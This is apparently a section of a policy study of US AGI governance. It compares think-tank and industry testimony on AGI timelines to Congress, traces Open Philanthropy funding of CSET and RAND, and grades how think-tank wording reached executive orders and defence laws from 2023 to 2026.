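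Clark also applied his timeline to the debate in Congress over whether to block states from regulating AI. He told Moulton that a federal framework would be ideal but that, with so little time, states should keep the ability to act if Congress did not. Moulton hoped this would influence votes on a bill later that week. But when Ro Khanna asked about compulsory testing, Clark said it was too early to decide and that he would like agreed tests within a year. By his 18-month estimate, that would have left Congress about six months to make them compulsory.

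### The testimony compared

The table includes two company insiders, Clark and Saunders, and one academic, Venkatasubramanian.

| Witness | Date or range | Source of the date | Definition used | Main requests | Members' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, RAND, March 2023 | "I do not know" | Own judgment | None | Outside audits; oversight of AI hardware | Peters feared that waiting to see the harms would be too slow |
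| Venkatasubramanian, Brown, March 2023 | None; not worried about AGI | Own judgment | None | Rules for AI already in use | As above |
| Toner, CSET, September 2024 | 10–20 years for many, 1–3 for some | Company staff | AI roughly as smart as a human | Disclosure, audits, whistleblower protection | Blumenthal stressed 1–3 years |
| Saunders, formerly OpenAI, September 2024 | As little as 3 years | Own judgment and OpenAI's results | OpenAI's: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Outside testing; independent oversight | Hawley praised insiders for speaking up |
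| Mitre, RAND, March 2025 | None; example set in "the next few years" | None cited | Human-level or better across many cognitive tasks | Plan for AGI; test defence strategy against five problems | Rounds and Rosen had opened with cyber tools and skills |
| Beall, AI Policy Network, June 2025 | Unknown, perhaps soon | "San Francisco consensus" | AGI undefined; superintelligence is to us as we are to snails | Classified testing; tighter chip controls | Moran agreed with his red line |
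| Clark, Anthropic, June 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Own and company judgment | "A country of geniuses in a data center" | Chip controls, federal testing, more government use of AI | Khanna asked about compulsory tests |
| Mahnken, CSBA, June 2025 | Hard or impossible to predict | Own judgment | None | Slow China; encourage American adoption | Johnson shared his worry about losing speed |

### Did the witnesses add evidence?

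Legislators had reason to want testimony from outside the technology industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, the series in which Toner appeared, overwhelmingly represented that industry. At Toner's hearing, Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, welcomed a panel with less at stake, saying that executives who testified always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying.

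The panel had less at stake, but most of its information about dates came from the companies. Toner reported what company staff believed, and Saunders relied partly on OpenAI's latest results. Nine months later, Beall passed on a consensus named after San Francisco, where the companies are based. A legislator who heard all three might conclude that they had reached similar views independently.

That mistake can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4. The official also thinks a well-informed witness is twice as likely to predict this if it is true as if it is false. Each independent prediction then doubles the odds, so after $n$ of them the odds are

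$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2^{n}.$$

After three independent predictions, the odds are 2 to 1, or a 67 per cent chance. If all three witnesses are repeating what the same company employees told them, there is only one prediction, and the chance is 33 per cent. Members of Congress are more likely to mistake repeated claims for independent predictions when a witness has a neutral affiliation, because they expect a researcher from Georgetown to have done separate research.

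Toner had served on OpenAI's board and known many people in the industry, so she could tell senators from her own experience that the engineers meant what they said. This is useful evidence against the view that AGI is only a sales pitch, though sincere engineers can still be wrong about the year. She also warned that no neutral method could settle the experts' disagreement, which gave senators a reason not to rely on any single date.

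Think tanks can supply independent evidence about things that can be counted. Beall told the China committee about an estimate by researchers at CNAS and IAPS that smugglers took about 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, was promoting a bill to track such chips, and Beall cited the estimate again when Moolenaar asked him about it. No witness had a comparable figure for progress towards AGI.

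The think-tank witnesses differed from the companies more in what they asked Congress to do than in their timelines. Clark supported federal testing but wanted to agree on the tests before deciding whether to require them. Toner wanted Congress to require disclosure and suggested compulsory audits for some systems, because without independent checks legislators must rely on what companies say about themselves. Under her proposal, licensed auditors could examine companies' confidential information. A future witness could then give Congress measurements that the companies had not chosen to publish.

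## Who pays and staffs the think tanks, and does it affect their view of timelines?

Josh Hawley had welcomed Helen Toner's panel because its members had less at stake than company executives. But Toner and Jason Matheny had both worked at CSET, which got nearly all its early money from one foundation, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). The foundation made grants to reduce "potential risks from advanced AI". Its main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

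### The money on record

Open Philanthropy recommended the grant that launched CSET in January 2019, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET's first director was Matheny, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. When Open Philanthropy added $42 million, CSET called the foundation its main funder and also thanked the Hewlett Foundation, a university network and Georgetown itself.

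Open Philanthropy began giving money to RAND in April 2023, nine months after Matheny became its president, and let him decide how to spend it. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation, explains in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* that it had been impressed by his work in intelligence, at CSET and in the White House. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the largest gift.

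| Date | Amount | Recipient and purpose | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Georgetown, to launch CSET | Open Philanthropy |
| By 2021 | $42 million | CSET, to fund it through 2025 | CSET |
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | RAND, for policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | RAND, for emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
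| April 2024 | $2.5 million | RAND, for policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | RAND, for training, its graduate school, China studies and a research fund | Good Ventures |

The five RAND gifts total $27 million. RAND takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so it could have survived without them, while CSET could hardly have existed without Open Philanthropy. But the gifts matter more than their share of RAND's budget suggests, because Matheny could use them to start work that no client had ordered. Researchers on a government contract study what the client asks about. RAND began its AGI work in December 2023, two months after the largest gift, though the timing doesn't prove that the gift paid for it.

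RAND says that donors have "no influence over research findings or recommendations". A donor could follow that rule and still affect which questions RAND studies.

Other institutes have a different mix of funders. CNAS's donors include Open Philanthropy, technology companies and defence contractors. Brookings accepts unrestricted donations from Google, Microsoft and other technology companies, but it published the July 2025 article suggesting that AI progress had slowed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published *AI as Normal Technology*, began with money from Columbia University and the Knight Foundation, whose wealth came from newspapers.

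### Who moved where

Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on government records, that while there he hired Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. The lender usually keeps paying the salary, so critics have described such staff as officials on a donor's payroll. Georgetown paid Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all the ethics rules, answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and was one of many AI experts Biden and Trump had hired this way.

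Toner's career connects the funder, the think tank and a company. She was an analyst at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, according to Longterm Wiki's *CSET (Center for Security and Emerging Technology)*, and while at CSET she served unpaid on OpenAI's board for two years. In 2023 she and three other directors voted to remove Sam Altman. She told 80,000 Hours that she was the only one of the four with strong professional roots away from the West Coast, so she did not depend on her reputation in Silicon Valley. If she is right, her Washington job made it easier for her to act against a company's chief executive, whereas people who worry about staff moving between companies and think tanks usually expect such ties to make that harder.

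Fellowships place people at more junior levels. The Horizon Institute for Public Service started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. It has placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones, and others in the White House, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and think tanks including RAND and the Heritage Foundation. These figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Many fellows later take permanent government jobs.

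Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on laws that affect their funder's interests. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work to the host office.

People also move from government back to think tanks. Pirate Wires reported that most of Biden's senior AI staff took jobs at universities and think tanks after leaving office, though some joined the industry. An official who asks an outside expert to assess a policy may therefore be asking someone who helped write it.

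### Politico's articles and the questions from Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised for Fortune in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The three senators helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that these fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

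That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October, particularly for the section that made companies report on their most powerful models. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated these findings in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee (2024)). RAND disputes the extent of its contribution. A spokesperson said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND has also said that Matheny had no role in writing the order. But the week before Biden signed it, Matheny told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed" an expected executive action.

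Cruz found all six of Jeff Alstott's recommendations in the finished order. Alstott had made them in public testimony six weeks before the signing, so anyone could have read what RAND wanted. He had given no date for AGI. If RAND influenced the order, it did so with proposals that officials could accept without believing in a short timeline.

In the same week as Politico's second article, House science committee leaders from both parties wrote to the agency setting up the government's new AI Safety Institute. They warned that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and lacked the improvements that come from expert criticism. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they also asked how the institute would choose the outside groups it funded. The concern about self-reference also applies to timelines when forecasters mostly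 cite one another.

Cruz's inquiry was more hostile. In July 2024 he asked four agencies to list their borrowed AI staff and explain who they were working for. He argued in his letter to the Commerce Secretary (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that AI companies were using these staff to influence policy "from the inside". He had a good point about disclosure. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), government auditors had praised the lending programme's flexibility in 2022 but found that nobody had complete data on how often agencies used it.

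In September Cruz asked RAND to name everyone who had advised the government on the order and anyone another organisation was paying. His letter mixed these reasonable questions with claims that the order was a plan to censor Americans. It also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors, although he had left in December 2023. Two months later, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*).

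The critics Politico quoted thought the network would spare companies from regulation, while Cruz thought it would lead to too much regulation. Both could be right only if the rules it favoured helped the largest companies by burdening their competitors, as Cruz believed. RAND's published proposals give this theory limited support. The reporting thresholds that Matheny suggested in April 2023 would have exempted small developers, but a competitor just above them would have found the paperwork harder to afford than Google would.

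### Company money and worried donors

An AI company profits when investors and customers believe AGI is near, which is why some critics call its predictions marketing. A donor who fears AGI may also want officials to take an early date seriously. The two are likely to differ more over policy, with the company asking for contracts, electricity and light regulation, and the donor asking for tests and limits. Toner's proposals for compulsory disclosure and audits, like Matheny's for compulsory reporting, look more like what a worried donor would want.

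The technology investor Eric Schmidt is closer to being a funder with a commercial interest in AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt's philanthropic organisation indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while he was heavily invested in AI companies.

Moskovitz belongs partly in both groups. He was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. That investment can't explain why Open Philanthropy founded CSET, or why CSET studied the chip supply chain in 2019, because Anthropic did not exist yet. The gifts to RAND came after the investment, so the timing doesn't rule out a connection. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He gave up the personal profit, but his charity will have more to give away if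 Anthropic succeeds.

This overlap may grow. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI. The next month, Anthropic announced plans to commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund. *Anthropic Has Set Aside 5 Percent for the Public* (Bailey, 2026) put the value of those shares at about $100 billion, based on the valuation the company was reportedly seeking. If such a fund gave a thousandth of that, or about $100 million, to policy research, it would match everything CSET raised for its first seven years.

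### Does the money change the conclusions?

Open Philanthropy's money does not seem to have made institutes expect AGI soon. CSET depended on that money the most, but it became known for studying chip factories and Chinese military contracts, and Toner told the Senate she did not know how much time was left. RAND depended on the foundation much less and did far more to put AGI in front of officials. RAND also published *Charting Multiple Courses*, which gives reasons to doubt that language models will lead to AGI.

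Open Philanthropy didn't have a short timeline to impose at first, either. A donor can pay people to prepare for AGI even if it thinks AGI is decades away. Ajeya Cotra was working at the foundation when she published her forecast of about 2050, and it has also supported the Forecasting Research Institute, whose superforecasters gave a similarly late date.

Some people in this network have worked against the views critics attribute to it. Toner collaborated with Narayanan and Kapoor on their test of AI research agents, and the results favoured longer timelines. Several Horizon fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. Toner is also more cautious about chip export controls than Anthropic, which wants them tightened. She thinks the case for restricting chipmaking equipment is solid, but told 80,000 Hours that restricting the chips themselves involves more trade-offs.

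These examples count against the idea that the donor dictates conclusions. They are weaker evidence against a subtler kind of influence, in which the donor pays people who already agree with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten analysts advise Washington on AI, and three of them think officials should plan for AGI within five years. A donor then pays for ten more, eight of whom think the same. The share who favour planning for early AGI rises from 30 per cent to

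$$\frac{3+8}{10+10} = 55\%.$$

The Washington Examiner noted that donors often choose people who already share their aims, which gives wealthy people's preferences more weight in the debate. An official who goes by the majority view can then get a different answer, even though nobody has changed their mind or written anything insincere.

In the same way, a foundation that mainly paid for research on AI's present harms could make sceptics seem more numerous than they are. In either case, an official should give less weight to agreement among several institutes when one donor funds them all. Shared funding should matter less for claims that outsiders can check, such as which firm makes a certain chipmaking machine.

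Open Philanthropy's grant pages list the applicants it funded but not those it rejected. If it published both groups' AGI timelines, without names, outsiders could see whether it favoured people who expected AGI soon.

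## Did think-tank language on AGI enter US strategy and law?

Politico and Ted Cruz looked for think-tank influence by tracing people and money. Official documents provide another kind of evidence, because anyone can compare their wording with the institutes' earlier publications.

Four questions help with each text: whether it uses the term AGI, how it defines it, whether it gives a date for AGI's arrival, and what links it to an institute. The link can then have one of three grades:

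- Borrowed wording: the text repeats a distinctive phrase, number or list that an institute had already published.
- Documented contact: a public record shows that an institute's staff advised the drafters, or that a drafter came from an institute.
- Shared vocabulary only: the text uses terms that companies, journalists and other officials were already using.

These grades measure the evidence for a link, which may understate influence that left no record, such as a phone call, or overstate the influence of a group that met the drafters several times but changed nothing. Dates can rule out a source. For example, the defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 directs the Pentagon to study AI "across multiple time horizons". RAND's review of AGI forecasting gives similar advice, but RAND published it three months after the law passed.

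President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for which RAND staff had sent written drafts, shows what a well-documented link looks like. Yet the order never mentions AGI. Its term was "dual-use foundation model", and it made companies report any training run that used more than $10^{26}$ operations. Six months earlier, Jason Matheny had suggested a threshold of $10^{27}$ bit operations. American chip export rules at the time multiplied the number of operations by the number of bits in each, and with 16-bit numbers that gives

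$$10^{26} \times 16 = 1.6 \times 10^{27}.$$

The order's threshold was therefore slightly higher than Matheny's, and the drafters expressed it differently. This looks more like a shared design than a copied number, so the order's grade is "documented contact". President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to advise it on China. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), released that November, made AGI its top recommendation, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves them ahead of other orders. All 12 commissioners voted for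 the report.

The recommendation gives no date for AGI, and its definition combines two milestones, which leaves unclear which one the programme should reach. It says AGI would be "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, which is how most people use the term. But it also says AGI would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues. He argued that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and he didn't want to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. He said less about why AGI was the right goal, saying only that it "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". He thought it critical for the United States to be the "first mover".

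The only link between this recommendation and think tanks is shared vocabulary. The commission heard 59 witnesses that year, some from think tanks, but its published summary doesn't connect any of them with the recommendation, and Kuiken didn't credit any. Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project five months before the recommendation and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but he didn't work for a think tank. American politicians also compare so many things to the Manhattan Project that the comparison doesn't show where the recommendation came from.

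*China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article Obsolete published the same day as the report, attacked the report's evidence. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages recommending an American race. The report offered nothing to support Helberg's claim. China's best-known AI plan, from 2017, set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry (about $190 billion in today's dollars) suggested ordinary industrial growth. The article also listed technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3".

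The mistakes matter less than the missing evidence about China. Confusing two product names doesn't mean the commission was wrong about China's intentions. Its members also received classified briefings, so they may have known more than they could publish. But they were asking Congress for a wartime effort, and the public could not check the reason for it. CNAS's later study found only mixed evidence that Beijing was pursuing AGI.

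The commission has kept its definition but broadened its argument. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on China's open AI models, repeats the 2024 wording in a glossary. But it mainly warns that China could gain an advantage by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the data, even if export controls limit the training of advanced models. RAND and Jeffrey Ding have made similar arguments about diffusion.

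USCC's *Recommendations*, the online list of the commission's advice, states that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, where the report uses "surpass". Errors like this can help trace where later texts got their wording. If a later bill repeated "usurp", its drafters would almost certainly have taken the definition from the website.

### From Senator Rounds's bill to section 1535

Congress did not create a Manhattan Project. On 31 July 2025, eight months after the commission's report, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI. A revised version became section 1535 of the fiscal year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The text is in AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

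| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| First duty | Analyse the current path towards AGI | Write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI |
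| Rival countries | Assess their path "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Assess their uses of AI, "including any pursuit" of AGI |
| Strategy | Adopt AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | Adopt, govern and oversee advanced AI, and assess whether people can override it |
| Money | Identify resources, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Estimate broad needs for funding, staff and infrastructure |
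| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The bill and the law have the same co-chairs, nearly the same members and the same deadlines. Both require the committee to study an unusual set of technologies, including neuromorphic computing (chips modelled on the brain) and cognitive science. These similarities show that the drafters of section 1535 worked from the Senate text, but not where Rounds's office got its ideas. In 2025, RAND also recommended backing brain-inspired computing, but many researchers work on it, so the overlap is weak evidence of a link to RAND.

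The revisions consistently present AGI as less certain. Rounds's bill directed the Pentagon to plan for adopting AGI, which implied that someone would build it, and said that rivals already had it as a goal. Section 1535 mentions AGI four times, always as something that advanced AI might become or that an adversary might pursue. This wording is closer to the uncertainty-first framing, and the law's instruction to look across several time horizons also fits that framing. Neither text gives a year for AGI.

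Removing the definition was a loss, because the committee must write a policy for systems that "approach" AGI without being told what AGI is. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM, under which AGI could match or exceed people "across any task". That is a stricter test than the "most cognitive tasks" in Rounds's bill, so it would put AGI later. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), written for members of Congress and their staff, describes the same committee without mentioning AGI, so its readers would expect a committee on AI strategy.

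### Who says they worked on it?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counts section 1535 among its "policy wins" and says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions". The group traces the final text to section 1626 of the Senate's defence bill and section 235 of the House's.

In the same article, the advocacy group says that it directly advocated for a provision on securing AI systems and helped another, on assessing AI models, survive the final negotiations between the two chambers. It praises two more provisions without claiming any part in them. Advocacy groups have an obvious reason to claim credit for a law, but this one was selective. Its account is enough for a grade of documented contact, though only on the group's own word. To show that the law borrowed its wording, the group would have to publish the language it sent to congressional offices.

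The public record shows that Rounds attended the March 2025 hearing where RAND's Jim Mitre testified about AGI. He introduced his bill four months later, but it uses none of the labels from Mitre's list of five problems. The bill covers adversaries' use of AGI and military applications, as Mitre's testimony did, but almost any defence committee interested in AGI would include those topics. The hearing may have prompted the bill, or Rounds may have attended because he was already interested in AGI.

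### Has the committee met?

The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, reported in *The NDAA* that as of 30 June no public material showed whether the Pentagon had met the deadline or the committee had held its first meeting. They didn't consider this alarming, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either event.

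Basumallik and colleagues were more concerned about what the committee could achieve. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Its members include the deputy defence secretary and the second-in-command of each military service, who are already busy and may pass the work to subordinates with less authority. If the committee meets only as often as the law requires, it will have met three or four times before it reports. They pointed out that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, but that others have existed mainly to show Congress that something was happening.

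The report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, which will be the first document the law requires the committee to make public. The committee then continues until the end of 2027 with no further report to write. Basumallik and colleagues thought those 11 months could matter more than the report if members of Congress keep asking what the Pentagon is doing with the findings.

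One senator asked early. On 3 March 2026 Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and requested a staff briefing within 60 days. The letter appears in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks wrote that nobody knew whether progress would be rapid or slow, and that it was "wise for the Department to prepare for a variety of possibilities". He suggested that the committee ask:

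- how large the gap is between American and Chinese AI, and how well the Pentagon can measure it;
- whether AI could speed up AI research enough to give one side an enduring lead;
- how China might sabotage American AI development;
- whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre, for example from its power use or cooling.

RAND, the Institute for Progress and *Superintelligence Strategy* have all discussed these questions. Banks credited none of them, so the letter counts only as shared vocabulary. His term for accelerating AI research, "rapid capability amplification", is unusual enough that finding it in an earlier institute paper would raise the grade. Banks also wrote of "so-called artificial general intelligence", which suggests that a senator can take the problem seriously without fully accepting the term.

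### A stronger proposal in 2026

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan offered a more ambitious amendment to the next year's defence bill. His proposal, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The officer would have to run tabletop exercises about AGI, write response plans for the crises in them and identify gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers. The officer would also assess the value of a secret Pentagon-led project to build AGI. That provision is the closest these later texts come to the commission's Manhattan Project, though Harrigan asked only for a study.

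The exercises and response plans sound like RAND's Day After AGI series and its "playbooks", but the Pentagon was running war games long before RAND turned to AGI, so this is also shared vocabulary. Harrigan's definition of AGI is a better clue. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a range of fields, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, "model autonomy" and persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy for testing dangerous abilities, tracked the same set of areas, with cybersecurity in place of cyber offence. The amendment also tells the Pentagon to study AI developers' "preparedness frameworks, scaling policies, and risk management frameworks".

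The most distinctive wording in the amendment therefore seems to come from a company. Many institutes study these frameworks, so one could have passed the wording on, but the amendment contains no sign of that. The borrowed definition is more practical than the commission's, because a tester can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, and the amendment would have the Pentagon define several tiers of AGI instead of a single threshold. It would be a poor definition for an economist, because AI could replace most office workers without being much use to someone building a weapon.

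### Where the term AGI is missing

Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI doesn't use the term "AGI". It refers to "frontier AI models", general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance. But it required the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two such models within 180 days, including tests of their ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. That ability is a form of automated AI research, which people who expect AGI soon watch most closely.

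Ben Buchanan, who had come to the White House from CSET, was the White House special adviser on AI when Biden signed the memorandum, so the link between CSET and the memorandum counts as documented contact. The following March, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that he expected something close to AGI within about four years. So the fact that the memorandum doesn't mention AGI isn't evidence that the people around it dismissed the idea.

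Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, doesn't mention AGI either, although several organisations that commented on it had written about AGI at length. The plan adopted neither Anthropic's predicted date nor the Foundation for American Innovation's distinction between weak and strong AGI. It does call for the government to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks and to invest in research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. People worried only about current models would want both measures, as would people who expect AGI soon.

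The plan has some of the best-documented links to think tanks. Dean Ball, by his own account its primary staff drafter, had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. He left the government weeks after the plan appeared and joined the Foundation for American Innovation. His career doesn't show which proposals he brought with him and which came from colleagues or the thousands of public comments. The grade is "documented contact".

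In June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409*, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Federal Register, 2026), on testing new models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order's cybersecurity provisions aim to expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced models. The order also tells agencies to recruit more cybersecurity specialists and tells prosecutors to prioritize crimes that use AI.

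Some of this order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked, according to the same explainer. An idea can therefore return to federal policy after the text that first contained it is gone, so anyone tracing it has to check revoked texts too. Biden's requirement that companies report on their largest models, which RAND had pressed for, did not return. Trump's order depends on the companies' consent. Its language on advanced AI is in such general use that shared vocabulary is its only link to think tanks.

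The Pentagon's AI strategy is more urgent than any of these texts. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo from Hegseth, which states that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He issued it three weeks after Congress told the Pentagon to plan carefully for AGI. The memo is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, so Hegseth could make the same argument whether he expected AGI in two years or 20. But it conflicts with the position of the institutes that want testing before deployment.

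### When the government renamed AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "Super Intelligence" as the replacement. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order describes the abilities of today's best systems as "a new era of Super Intelligence".

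The order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to everything that an existing law calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, such as a program that recommends films. The term's use on federal websites therefore doesn't mean that the government believes superintelligence has already arrived.

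The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Agencies have applied the new name unevenly. Giella found that the Energy Department had announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", although half of the 12 projects it listed still had "AI" in their names. In November the Pentagon renamed the office of its chief AI officer, who sits on the section 1535 committee. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the office's mission and programmes would stay the same. The order doesn't apply to statutes, so the committee's legal name is still the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

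Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the term "super intelligence" for models that have reached that standard or are close to it. The distinction matters because if a think tank warns the Pentagon about superintelligence in 2027, an official may reasonably think the warning is about software already on office computers.

### The texts compared

None of the texts that name AGI gives a year for its arrival, so the companies' dates did not get into them. The texts that use the term also tend to lack documented links to institutes on the subject. The commission, which used it most prominently, has no such link, while the three White House texts with the clearest links to institutes avoid the term. The exceptions are Rounds's bill, whose sponsor had heard RAND's testimony on AGI, and section 1535, which an outside group says it helped to shape.

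| Text | Main term | What the term covers | Link to institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Large models that could seriously threaten security | Documented contact (RAND) |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Frontier AI model | General-purpose systems near the cutting edge | Documented contact (CSET) |
| USCC recommendation, November 2024 | AGI | As good as people in every domain, and better than the best at every task | Shared vocabulary only |
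| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Frontier AI | Left undefined | Documented contact (Mercatus; public comments) |
| S. 2604, July 2025 | AGI | Could match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks | Documented contact (RAND testimony to its sponsor; no known drafting role) |
| Section 1535, December 2025 | Advanced AI, including AGI | More advanced than any existing system; AGI undefined | Documented contact, self-reported (Americans for Responsible Innovation) |
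| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Advanced AI | New models that companies may let the government test | Shared vocabulary only |
| Harrigan amendment, June 2026 (proposed) | AGI | Matches or exceeds experts in fields such as weapons and hacking | Shared vocabulary only; definition resembles OpenAI's categories |
| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | Super Intelligence | Everything the law already called AI | Shared vocabulary only |

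## Why did officials take up some framings and not others?

Think tanks offered Washington dated forecasts, contingency plans, warnings about a race with China and, from sceptics, advice to stop thinking about AGI. Officials included the race warnings and contingency plans in their texts much more readily than the dates or the sceptics' advice. There are at least five possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

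| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with competition against China | Officials adopt what promises a lead over China and drop what might cost one | Both sides of a dispute invoke China |
| An existing agency can do the work | Officials choose tasks that suit an office's present staff and powers | They give a task to an office without the expertise |
| Politics of the administration | One president rejects what another accepted, on the same facts | An administration adopts what it came in opposing |
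| Trusted messengers | Officials ignore a warning until someone they trust repeats it | They act on a warning from someone they distrust |
| Demonstrated capability | Policy changes soon after an AI system does something new | Policy changes while the technology stays the same |

More than one explanation can be true. In about ten weeks of spring 2026, the Trump White House moved towards overseeing advanced AI, cancelled an executive order hours before the signing, signed a similar one, and then imposed controls that took one company's models offline. Some possible causes changed between these decisions and others didn't, which helps tell the explanations apart.

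### Sacks and the "Goldilocks" outcome

The Trump administration was at first hostile to warnings about AI. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled. That August David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, published a long statement dismissing the idea of a rapid take-off to AGI. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it in full.

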